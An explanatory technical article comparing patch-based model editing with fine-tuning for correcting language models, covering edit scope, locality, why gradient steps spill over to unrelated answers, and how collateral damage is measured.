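# Patch-based model editing compared with fine-tuning

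## What it means to correct a trained model

Model editing means correcting a trained neural network's output for one input, or a small set of inputs, without retraining the whole network. Developers of language models commonly want this because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data and because some of its mistakes are found only after release. They can fine-tune the model, which means training its existing weights (the numbers that determine its output) a little further on the right answer. Or they can leave those weights alone and add a small new part, called a patch, that is meant to act only on the inputs concerned. The choice matters because correcting one answer can also change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

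Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026). A model whose training data ends in June 2026 still names Starmer. A user might ask it the following five questions before and after a correction.

| Question | Answer before | Answer wanted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
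| Who heads the British government? | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Who was prime minister of the UK in 2025? | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer |
| Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |
| What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 102 |

The first two answers should change and the other three should stay. The question about 2025 is tricky because it shares most of its words with the first question and used to have the same answer, so a model that has only learned to replace "Starmer" with "Burnham" will get it wrong. A small rewording can also change whether an answer needs updating. The answer to "Who was the previous prime minister?" used to be Rishi Sunak and is now Keir Starmer.

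### Edit scope and the three requirements

Write f for the model before the edit and f′ for the model after it, so that f(x) is the old model's answer to an input x. An edit starts from a pair (xₑ, yₑ), an input and the answer the developer wants for it, where f(xₑ) ≠ yₑ. The edit scope S is the set of all inputs whose answers the edit ought to change. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define it as the inputs whose true label the edit affects. If y\*(x) stands for the right answer to x once the edit holds, a perfect edit satisfies

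f′(x) = y\*(x) for x inside S

f′(x) = f(x) for x outside S

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler version with yₑ in place of y\*(x). This works for paraphrases because they all share one answer. The edit also matters for "Which country is Andy Burnham prime minister of?", but the right answer there is a country, so yₑ would be wrong.

Researchers usually split this condition into three requirements:

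- Reliability: f′(xₑ) = yₑ. The corrected input now gets the desired answer.
- Generality: f′(x) = y\*(x) for the other inputs in S, such as paraphrases.
- Locality: f′(x) = f(x) for every input outside S. Collateral damage is the failure of this condition.

Reliability, generality and locality are each easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together. A lookup table that intercepts the exact string "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" is perfectly reliable and local, but as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformer-Patcher*, the slightest change of wording defeats it. A model that answers "Andy Burnham" to everything is reliable and handles every paraphrase, but it is useless because it gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

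Locality, defined this way, doesn't depend on whether the original model's answers were correct. If the old model got an unrelated question wrong, the edited model should get it wrong in the same way. *HoReN* (2026), a recent editing method, follows this convention and scores locality by comparing the edited model's output with the original's, token by token. Huang and colleagues instead define locality as remaining accurate on irrelevant inputs. An example from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two definitions can give different results. The paper used a separate network, trained to produce weight updates, to change a small question-answering model's answer for the president of Mexico from Enrique Peña Nieto to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. When asked for the vice president of Mexico, the edited model also answered López Obrador. Before the edit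 it had given a different wrong name, since Mexico has no vice president. The changed answer is a locality failure under the first definition but not under Huang and colleagues' definition, because the original answer was also wrong.

The scope of an edit can be hard to define. Mitchell and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, describe two kinds of difficult input. A hard in-scope input requires some reasoning from the edit, as with "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister". A hard out-of-scope input only resembles the edit, as the question about France does. They concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and in practice they use a dataset of examples to define it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) widens the scope because changing one fact implies changes to related facts, and reports that prominent editing methods often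 fail to make these related changes.

ABC7 New York describes Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester until recently, so a model trained in June may well name him as mayor. That answer is now out of date too, but the edit doesn't supply a new name, and neither line of the definition settles whether the old answer should stay. Problems like this motivate the critique in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), which lists 12 open problems with the standard formulation, including how to define the task precisely. They mostly affect inputs near the edit. The answer to 17 × 6 should clearly stay the same, so a change there is much easier to call damage than a change to the mayor of Greater Manchester.

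### What there is to change inside the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token's hidden state separately. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Matrices of weights determine all of these steps.

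Training adjusts the weights by gradient steps. For a correction, the developer first needs a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The usual choice is L = −log p(yₑ | xₑ). If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. The gradient ∇L then holds, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every trained weight a short way in the opposite direction:

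W ← W − α∇L

where α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. One step rarely suffices, so the developer repeats it. In its naive form, fine-tuning trains on each correction alone until the model has learned it, with nothing to protect other behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues' 2021 version, for example, stops when the desired answer has become the model's most likely one, or after 100 steps.

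Much of the work on editing concentrates on the feed-forward part. It holds about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and it has a structure that suggests where a correction might go. Leaving out a constant term at the end, its computation is

FFN(q) = Act(qK + b)V

Here q is the hidden state coming in, K and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of offsets, and Act is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Each column of K is a "key" kᵢ, and the matching row of V is a "value" vᵢ. The layer compares q with every key, which gives a set of activations aᵢ = Act(q·kᵢ + bᵢ), and then adds up the values in proportion:

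FFN(q) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Suppose q = (1, 2). A key (1, 0) with offset −0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the layer adds half of that key's value to the output. A key (−1, 0) with offset 0 gives −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so its value adds nothing. The layer therefore works like a soft lookup that outputs the values of the keys the input matches.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether the keys in a trained model match patterns people can recognise. They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, sampled 160 keys, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these patterns were often superficial, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", while one upper-layer key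 responded to text about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the actual next word of its key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each slot holds one fact. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its values' top predictions.

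Newer models have changed the formula somewhat. According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have largely replaced the plain kind, and the most common version, SwiGLU, appears in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. It computes two products from the incoming hidden state, passes one through a non-linear function, multiplies the two together entry by entry, and only then applies the last matrix. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats the extra matrix as a way of reweighting the keys, so the output remains a weighted sum of values. (This built-in "gate" is part of the original model and is unrelated to the gate of a patch, described below.)

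*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) retested the key-value view on models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It compared the layers' own keys and values with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable features, and found the two about equally interpretable. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

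One test measures how well a classifier can read properties of a text from the activations. The feed-forward layer of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.83 and the autoencoder 0.85, but a transformer with random weights scored 0.80.

### Two routes to a correction

Yao and colleagues sort editing methods by whether they modify the model's parameters or preserve them. Fine-tuning modifies them, as do methods that calculate a weight change directly and methods that use a second network to produce the change, like the one in the Mexican example. All of these methods replace old weights with new ones, which are then used in answering every input. Nothing in the procedure itself confines the effect to the edit scope.

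The second route freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of new parameters, the patch. In key-value terms, the smallest patch adds one key and one value, as Huang and colleagues do. Such a patch needs a gate, which determines for each input whether the patch acts. While the gate stays shut, the model computes exactly what it computed before, so f′(x) = f(x) holds by construction. This is the main attraction of patching, but its value depends on the gate opening for the right inputs. The patch can spoil the answer to the question about France, just as fine-tuning might, if the gate opens for it, and the edit lacks generality if the gate stays shut for "Who heads the British government?"

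Comparisons between the two routes often include restrained forms of fine-tuning, and three of them recur:

- FT+KL adds a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on a sample of other inputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- FT-EWC uses elastic weight consolidation, a technique from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which ties each weight to its old value as if by a spring, with stiffer springs for more important weights.
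- FT-L trains a single layer and limits how far any of its weights may move.

The details vary between papers. In *WISE* (2024), FT-EWC estimates importance from past edits, so it protects those edits more directly than the rest of the model's knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses FT+L for the limited version, which caps the change to each weight at 0.0005 in GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 in the larger GPT-J. Yao and colleagues describe FT-L only as fine-tuning one chosen layer, so the same label in two results tables may refer to different procedures.

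### From one correction to a stream of them

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, posed the task of changing chosen facts in a transformer while keeping the rest. For example, when an athlete breaks the marathon world record, the model should learn the new record holder's name and forget nothing else. If F is the set of facts a model has memorised, A the facts to replace and B their replacements, the goal is a model that holds (F ∖ A) ∪ B. This resembles continual learning, the older problem of teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones, but here the new material contradicts something the model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues judged it impractical to correct the training data and train again for only a few facts, since someone would have to find every affected passage in a huge body of text and then pay for the retraining. They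 proposed a constrained form of fine-tuning instead.

Early work on editing mostly studied one correction at a time. In the default test, as Yao and colleagues describe it, researchers make an edit, measure the result, and undo the edit before making the next. A deployed model has to keep its corrections while new mistakes appear, and each mistake can mislead many users until somebody fixes it. Huang and colleagues therefore extended the task to sequential editing, in which the corrections accumulate. The model starts as f₀ and receives a stream of inputs with known right answers. The editor produces a new version only when the current model answers an input incorrectly, and that version then receives the next input.

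In sequential editing, each new edit must also preserve the earlier ones, which a test of a single edit cannot check. Small losses can also build up. Suppose that every edit changed one unrelated answer in a thousand, independently of the others, and that no answer changed back. Each edit would look almost perfectly local, but after 1,000 edits only about 37% of the unrelated answers would be intact. Real edits may not follow this pattern, but *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) describes locality as necessary but insufficient, because repeated editing can degrade earlier edits and the model's wider knowledge even when each edit seems to have succeeded.

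## Why training on one example changes answers to others

Fine-tuning can change unrelated answers because a model uses the same weights for every input. A gradient step on the question about the British prime minister changes weights that the model also uses to answer the question about France. How much the second answer changes depends on how much the model's internal representations of the two questions overlap. For a single layer, a few lines of algebra give the exact change.

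### One gradient step in one layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. When the model reads the question that needs correcting, the layer receives a vector u and outputs Wu. Training then computes an error signal δ, which holds, for each number in the output, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number grew slightly. As Mitchell and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper, the gradient for the weights is

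∇L = δuᵀ

This is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢuⱼ. The weight in that position multiplies uⱼ and adds the result to output i, so raising the weight by a small amount raises output i by uⱼ times that amount, and the loss by δᵢuⱼ times that amount.

One gradient step turns W into W − αδuᵀ. For any input x, the layer's output then shifts by

−αδ(u·x)

where u·x is the dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. The output for the corrected input itself shifts by −αδ(u·u). Call this D, the correction the developer wants. The shift for any other input is then

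D × (u·x)/(u·u)

The learning rate appears only inside D, so a smaller step shrinks the correction and the side effect in the same proportion.

Suppose u = (2, 1) and the layer has a single output, which should rise by 1. Since u·u = 5, the step adds (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2) to the weights. Other inputs receive the following shares of the correction.

| Input to the layer | u·x | Share of the correction |
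|---|---|---|
| Corrected question, (2, 1) | 5 | 100% |
| Paraphrase, (1.9, 0.9) | 4.7 | 94% |
| Unrelated question, (1, 1) | 3 | 60% |
| Unrelated question, (3, 0) | 6 | 120% |
| Unrelated question, (−1, 2) | 0 | 0% |

The paraphrase gets nearly all of the correction, as it should. The input (3, 0) gets more than the corrected question does, because an input's share depends on its length as well as its direction. The share equals the cosine of the angle between x and u, multiplied by the length of x relative to u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones, so only the orthogonal input gets no correction. The input (3, 0) has a cosine of 0.89 with u and is 1.34 times as long, so its share is about 1.2.

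A shift doesn't always change the answer. Suppose the layer produces the model's final scores and the correction raises the score for "Burnham" by 5 points on the British question. If the question about France receives 60% of that increase, its score for "Burnham" rises by 3 points. The answer stays "Macron" if "Macron" was 7 points ahead, but changes to "Burnham" if the lead was only 2.

The same algebra applies to both matrices in a feed-forward layer. For the value matrix V, the input is the list of activations, so the step changes each value vᵢ in proportion to its activation aᵢ. The correction therefore changes every value whose key was active on the corrected question, and other inputs use those values too. Two inputs that each activated a random 10% of a layer's 4,096 keys, the low end of Geva and colleagues' range, would share about 41 keys. At the high end, 50%, they would share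 about 1,024. With ReLU, activations are never negative, so every shared key increases the overlap.

A real question also contains several tokens, so the gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token. An unrelated question can overlap with any term in the sum. For example, "Who is the president of France?" shares "Who is the" with the question being corrected.

### Why hidden states are rarely orthogonal

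A model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states has room to keep unrelated inputs apart. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so an unrelated input vector of equal length would receive less than 2% of the correction. Trained models don't spread their hidden states out like this. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often crowding into a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated pieces of text. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine in a language model typically lies between 0 and 1.

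Token vectors tend to point in somewhat similar directions even before the first layer. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compares the input token vectors of various models, and in almost all of them most cosines are positive, sometimes by a wide margin. For BERT, an older language model, *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites earlier work that found an extreme average cosine of about 0.99 between text representations, although those representations average over all the tokens in a text and so lose some of the differences between them.

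Researchers disagree about the cause. Bernas and colleagues list several candidates, including the training objective, the uneven frequency of words and the attention mechanism, and warn that some earlier conclusions rest on fragile measures. Whatever the cause, an unrelated input vector of equal length receives 30% of the correction at a cosine of 0.3.

In the worked example, the first coordinate could represent something nearly all questions have in common, and the second what is specific to the British prime minister. The corrected question is (2, 1), so the step adds 0.4 to the shared weight and only 0.2 to the specific one. The shared weight then accounts for 0.8 of the desired rise of 1. A gradient step changes weights more when their inputs are more active, and the most active inputs may have little to do with the fact being corrected.

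In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), Baser, Yildiz and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts side effects in real models. They measured overlap as the cosine between two facts' hidden states at one middle layer, then edited one fact and measured how far the model's output for the other moved. They used 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models and tried five editing methods. The rank correlation between overlap and movement was 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

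This is good evidence that overlap matters, with two reservations. All five methods change existing weights, but none was ordinary fine-tuning. Baser and colleagues also chose the pairs to span a wide range of side effects, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random sampling.

Some editing methods allow for the crowding. ROME, the method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, calculates a weight change directly and discounts directions that many inputs share. It uses a matrix C that records how common each direction is, and the share for another input becomes

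(C⁻¹u)·x / (C⁻¹u)·u

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this ratio in six model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. Most values were close to zero, and they were closer in larger models. But some pairs of facts overlapped far more than most, and they found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. An edit therefore affects some unrelated facts even with the discount, which a plain gradient step lacks.

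Hu and colleagues also extended the formula to a series of edits. The disturbance to an old fact is the sum of each later edit's correction times its share. The first edit in a series is therefore subject to more interference than the last. They argue that the total grows in proportion to the number of edits, but shares can be negative, so some terms may cancel.

### From one layer to the whole network

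A language model has many layers, and fine-tuning may change all of them at once. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the combined effect. Let p(x) be the model's predicted probabilities for the next token after input x. If the model takes one gradient step on the correction (xₑ, yₑ), then approximately

change in log p(x) ≈ −α 𝒜(x) 𝒦(x, xₑ) 𝒢(xₑ, yₑ)

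The factors are easiest to follow from right to left.

𝒢 is the model's predicted probabilities for the corrected input minus the desired ones. Suppose the model gives "Starmer" a probability of 0.95, "Burnham" 0.01 and everything else 0.04. The desired probabilities are 0, 1 and 0, so the gaps are 0.95, −0.99 and 0.04. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step pushes "Burnham" up and "Starmer" down almost equally hard. Both pushes are harmful if they also change the answer to the question about who was prime minister in 2025. As the model learns, the gaps shrink and the pushes weaken.

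𝒦 measures how strongly the push on xₑ affects the scores for x. Each input has its own gradients, which describe how its scores change with a small change in each weight. 𝒦 multiplies the gradients of the two inputs, so it is large when the same weights strongly affect the scores for both. For a single layer that outputs the scores directly, 𝒦 reduces to the dot product u·x from the worked example.

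In a deeper network, each layer contributes its own dot product of the two inputs' hidden states, weighted by how similarly that layer's output affects their scores. Training can therefore change the answer to an input whose hidden state is orthogonal to the training example's in one layer but overlaps with it in others. Contributions from different layers can also cancel.

𝒜 accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. If every score rose by the same amount, no probability would change, so 𝒜 subtracts the average rise, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose the first two factors raise the score of "Burnham" by 1 on the question about France and leave the other scores unchanged. If "Burnham" has a probability of 1% there, its log-probability rises by 0.99 and that of "Macron" falls by only 0.01. If "Burnham" has a probability of 90%, its log-probability rises by just 0.1.

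The formula is a first-order approximation. It assumes the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. It also describes only one prediction at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) therefore applies it to the first token of an answer, since later tokens depend on what the model has already written.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, and had almost no effect on a 0. With continued training, the effect between 4 and 9 grew for a while, then faded as the network approached its final state.

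The overlap here matches the similarity a person would see in the shapes, but in language models the overlap can be less intuitive. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that such carry-over may explain some hallucinations after fine-tuning, in which facts from the answer to one question appear in the answer to another.

### Why naive fine-tuning does more damage than a single step

In the single-layer example, each training step adds another multiple of the same vector u to the weights, so extra steps don't change the share of the correction that each input receives. The input (1, 1) receives 60% whether training takes one step or fifty, but the total correction grows with each step. If "Burnham" starts at 1%, its score must rise by about 4.6 to reach 50%, which normally makes it the top answer, and by about 9.2 to reach 99%. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the side effect on other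 inputs is twice as large at 99%. The loss never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps raising the score until a stopping rule ends it.

In a deep network, repeated training steps also change how much training on one example affects the answers to others. Training alters the early layers, which changes the inputs to the later ones, and the first-order approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move away from their starting point. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on how far the weights can move. This limit grows in proportion to training time in naive fine-tuning, which has nothing to pull the weights back, but levels off when training includes a pull towards their original values. The result assumes a squared-error loss, and an upper limit shows only how far the weights could drift.

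In their 2021 experiments, Mitchell and colleagues found that a high learning rate damaged locality, while a low one made edits slow. They settled on rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, depending on the model.

A single example also doesn't specify how far the correction should extend. It is consistent with answering "Burnham" only when asked about the current British prime minister, but also with answering "Burnham" to every question. The example's gradient also reflects accidental features, such as the question's exact wording, and many of these would partly cancel out in a batch of varied examples. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that training on each example to convergence before moving to the next gives unstable gradients and lets later edits overwrite earlier ones.

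Finally, naive fine-tuning lacks a safeguard that ordinary training has. A large training set contains many statements about the French president. If a step on some other text makes "Macron" less likely, the gap 𝒢 on those statements widens, and the next step on one of them makes "Macron" more likely again. Ren's formula for a full pass through a dataset includes both the influence of other examples and the influence of the example itself. When the training data contains only the British correction, the question about France has no such influence on its own answer. That answer can change completely without affecting the loss, so no later step corrects it.

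### When a new fact spreads to unrelated answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how learning a single surprising text affects a model's other answers. They call this side effect priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to a later one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated most of Outlandish, their collection of 1,320 test texts. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words. One text links joy with the colour vermilion.

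Sun and colleagues trained a model on each of these texts in a separate run. For 20 to 40 consecutive batches, the text filled one of the eight places in each batch, and ordinary training data filled the other seven. This is gentler than naive fine-tuning, in which the correction would make up the whole batch.

The researchers then gave the model the openings of sentences on the same theme, such as the colour of sand or of polluted water, and checked how likely the keyword was to come next. The priming score is

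average over openings of p(keyword after training) / p(keyword before training)

A score of 1 means no change. If the probability of "vermilion" after an opening about sand rose from 0.01% to 1%, that opening would contribute 100. The ratio can be large even if the keyword remains rare, but in these tests the keyword often displaced answers the model had previously given with high certainty. After learning the text about joy, one model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. Priming was much weaker for openings on a different theme but didn't disappear, which is roughly what the overlap account would predict.

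The model's probability for the keyword in its original context was the best predictor of priming among eight measurements taken before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was above that. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. In PaLM 2 it appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

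A natural explanation is that an unlikely keyword has further to rise. Its score must increase by about 11.5 to raise its probability from one in 100,000 to 50%, but only by about 2.2 to raise it from one in ten to 50%. The gap 𝒢 is similar at the start in both cases (0.99999 and 0.9), but it stays large for longer when the keyword starts at the lower probability.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts that the model memorised faster also caused more priming. They found no such link in Llama and Gemma, and they say the mechanism remains unknown. The study is therefore strong evidence that one text can affect many unrelated answers, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

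Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce priming, by 50% to 95% according to their summary. The first is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a claim that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". The researchers tried this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

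After training, the second method discards the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut the median priming score by 96%. Memorisation stayed largely intact, and the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama.

The second result is surprising because large weight changes usually matter most for learning. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both what the model had learned and the priming. The largest changes may fall on weights that many inputs use, like the shared weight in the worked example, but Sun and colleagues did not establish this.

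### Overlap also carries an edit to paraphrases

The overlap that causes collateral damage also lets a correction carry over to paraphrases. In the worked example, the paraphrase received 94% of the correction and (1, 1) received 60% because both overlap with the training input. If every input were orthogonal to every other, a gradient step would correct only the exact wording used in training.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, provide evidence that this overlap can help. They edited facts with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, and checked whether logically related answers changed as they should. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen in the model, for instance, the model's answer about his main language should also change. Related answers were more likely to update correctly when their gradients pointed in a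 similar direction to the edited fact's gradient. The correlation reached 0.85 in some tests. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, the gradients barely overlapped and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

The same study shows that sentences with opposite meanings can overlap inside a model. After the DiCaprio edit, which trained models to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two sentences had very similar gradients, so the edit made "Syria" a more likely answer to both.

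One of Qin and colleagues' results fits the overlap account less well. For facts that should have stayed the same, they found no significant correlation between gradient overlap and the change in the answer's probability. Baser and colleagues found a moderate correlation for gradients (0.31 to 0.69) and a stronger one for hidden states. The results may differ because Qin and colleagues recorded whether the probability rose or fell, while Baser and colleagues recorded only the size of the change. If side effects go in both directions, a connection could appear in the second measure but not the first. Both studies report correlations, so neither proves that overlap causes the changes.

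A developer could try to remove only the harmful overlap. In the worked example, adding (0, 1) to the weights instead of (0.4, 0.2) still raises the output for the corrected question by 1. The paraphrase receives 90% of that change, and the output for the unrelated input (3, 0) no longer changes. But the share for (1, 1) rises from 60% to 100%, and the share for (−1, 2) rises from zero to 200%. Protecting (3, 0) has increased the unwanted change to other inputs, so a developer who protects a sample of inputs needs that sample to represent the rest.

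A cutoff would handle this example better. The paraphrase has a cosine of more than 0.999 with the corrected question, and the closest unrelated input has a cosine of 0.95, so applying the whole correction above 0.97 and none of it below would give the desired result for every input in the table. A gradient step on a linear layer can't produce this cutoff because it spreads the correction in proportion to overlap. A gate can implement the cutoff if paraphrases lie closer to the corrected question than unrelated inputs do, but the negated sentence about DiCaprio suggests that they won't always.

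## How collateral damage is measured

Researchers use "locality" to mean three different things: that an edited model gives the same outputs as before, that it keeps its accuracy on a task, or that it keeps its general capability, measured by scores on broad benchmarks. Only the first requires f′(x) = f(x). Accuracy and benchmark scores combine results across questions, so new correct answers can offset new errors.

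Suppose a model answers 1,000 unrelated questions before and after an edit, with the following results.

| Before the edit | After the edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 340 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 420 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 42%, although 240 answers have changed and 60 that used to be right are now wrong.

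In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested it on unrelated questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset common in editing research. The share of correct-answer tokens that the model ranked first rose from 38.6% to 43.3%. But the most likely token to follow the question stayed the same for only 46.0% of questions, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed how much the outputs changed. Some of those changes are probably harmless, since "Emmanuel Macron" and "The president is Emmanuel Macron" begin with different tokens but give the same answer.

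### Comparing outputs before and after

In their 2021 paper, Mitchell and colleagues call an edit local if the model's probabilities for randomly chosen unrelated inputs barely move. They define this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over those inputs:

average over x of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p′(·|x))

where p gives the probabilities before the edit, p′ gives those after it, and

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p′(y)]

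The sum runs over all possible outputs y, and the divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Macron" on the question about France from 90% to 60%, raises that of "Burnham" from 1% to 31%, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The divergence is about 0.33, although the model's top answer is still "Macron". If two answers to another question start at 51% and 49% and swap probabilities, the top answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

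KL divergence registers damage before an answer changes, which matters in sequential editing because small shifts can add up. It doesn't count changed answers, and because it is an average, it can be the same for a slight shift on every question and a large shift on a few.

Liu and colleagues propose a measure that is easier to interpret. If Sₖ(x) is the set of the k most likely next tokens before the edit and S′ₖ(x) the set afterwards, the score is the share they have in common:

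|Sₖ(x) ∩ S′ₖ(x)| / k

With k = 1, this simply checks whether the top token is the same. Larger values of k also register changes among the runners-up.

One experiment compared these measures with accuracy by varying the strength of MEMIT's penalty on changes to other facts over a 10,000-fold range. As the penalty weakened, the average KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552, and the share of questions with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Accuracy against the dataset's answers stayed between 22% and 24%.

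Part of the reason is that the model never gave many of those answers before editing, so an accuracy test can't record their loss. In a separate check on 2,000 ZsRE questions, the unedited model agreed with the dataset's answer only about a third of the time. Even when it agreed, it almost never used the same words.

In this experiment, KL divergence and top-token overlap changed with the penalty, which is partly to be expected because all three concern distance from the original model. The experiment doesn't show that the changed outputs were worse. In Liu and colleagues' version, both measures cover only the first token after the question, so neither would detect a long answer that starts the same way and then goes wrong. The two measures can also rank methods differently. On ZsRE, WISE preserved the top token more often than MEMIT did (53.1% against 46.0%), but its KL divergence was about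 three times as high.

### Comparing accuracy before and after

Although Mitchell and colleagues define locality through KL divergence, their results tables report drawdown, the loss of performance on other data:

accuracy drawdown = accuracy before − accuracy after

perplexity drawdown = perplexity after − perplexity before

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

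In Mitchell and colleagues' question-answering tests, plain fine-tuning had an accuracy drawdown below 0.001, which suggests almost no damage. In text generation, its perplexity drawdown reached 0.938. The models and tasks also differed, so the metric alone doesn't explain the contrast. The researchers suggest that the low figures for their largest question-answering models may be misleading. These models may not have been fully trained on the task, so each edit may have given them a little more training, and the resulting improvement could have hidden damage to individual answers.

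Huang and colleagues use ratios instead of differences, and add a check on earlier corrections. If f₀ is the original model and f_T the model after T edits, their three measures are

edit retain rate = (corrected inputs that f_T still answers as desired) / T

training retain rate = (right answers from f_T on training data) / (right answers from f₀ on the same data)

test retain rate = (right answers from f_T on test data) / (right answers from f₀ on the same data)

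The training retain rate uses 10,000 examples that the original model was trained on, and the test retain rate uses examples that were not in its training data. A model could keep its memorised answers but lose some of its ability to handle new questions, or the reverse.

The last two ratios can exceed 1. In a fact-checking experiment, fine-tuning all the weights with a KL penalty gave a test retain rate of 1.011, so the edited model got slightly more test questions right than the original. The same model kept only 49% of its corrections, which the test retain rate does not measure.

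Both ratios also ignore changes from one wrong answer to another. In the question-answering experiment, the original model answered only 23.1% of the test questions correctly. An edit could change its answers to all the rest to different wrong answers without affecting the test retain rate.

Huang and colleagues also spot new errors during sequential editing by comparing the number of corrections the model needed with the number of mistakes the original model would have made on the same stream of questions. In one long run, fine-tuning with a KL penalty needed 2,821 corrections, while the original model would have made 2,766 mistakes. Editing must therefore have caused at least 55 new errors, and possibly many more if it also prevented some of the old ones.

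Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, introduce an editing method called GRACE and state its goal as unchanged behaviour on the model's training data. What they measure is closer to retained accuracy:

test retention = (1/N) Σ m(f_T(xᵢ), yᵢ)

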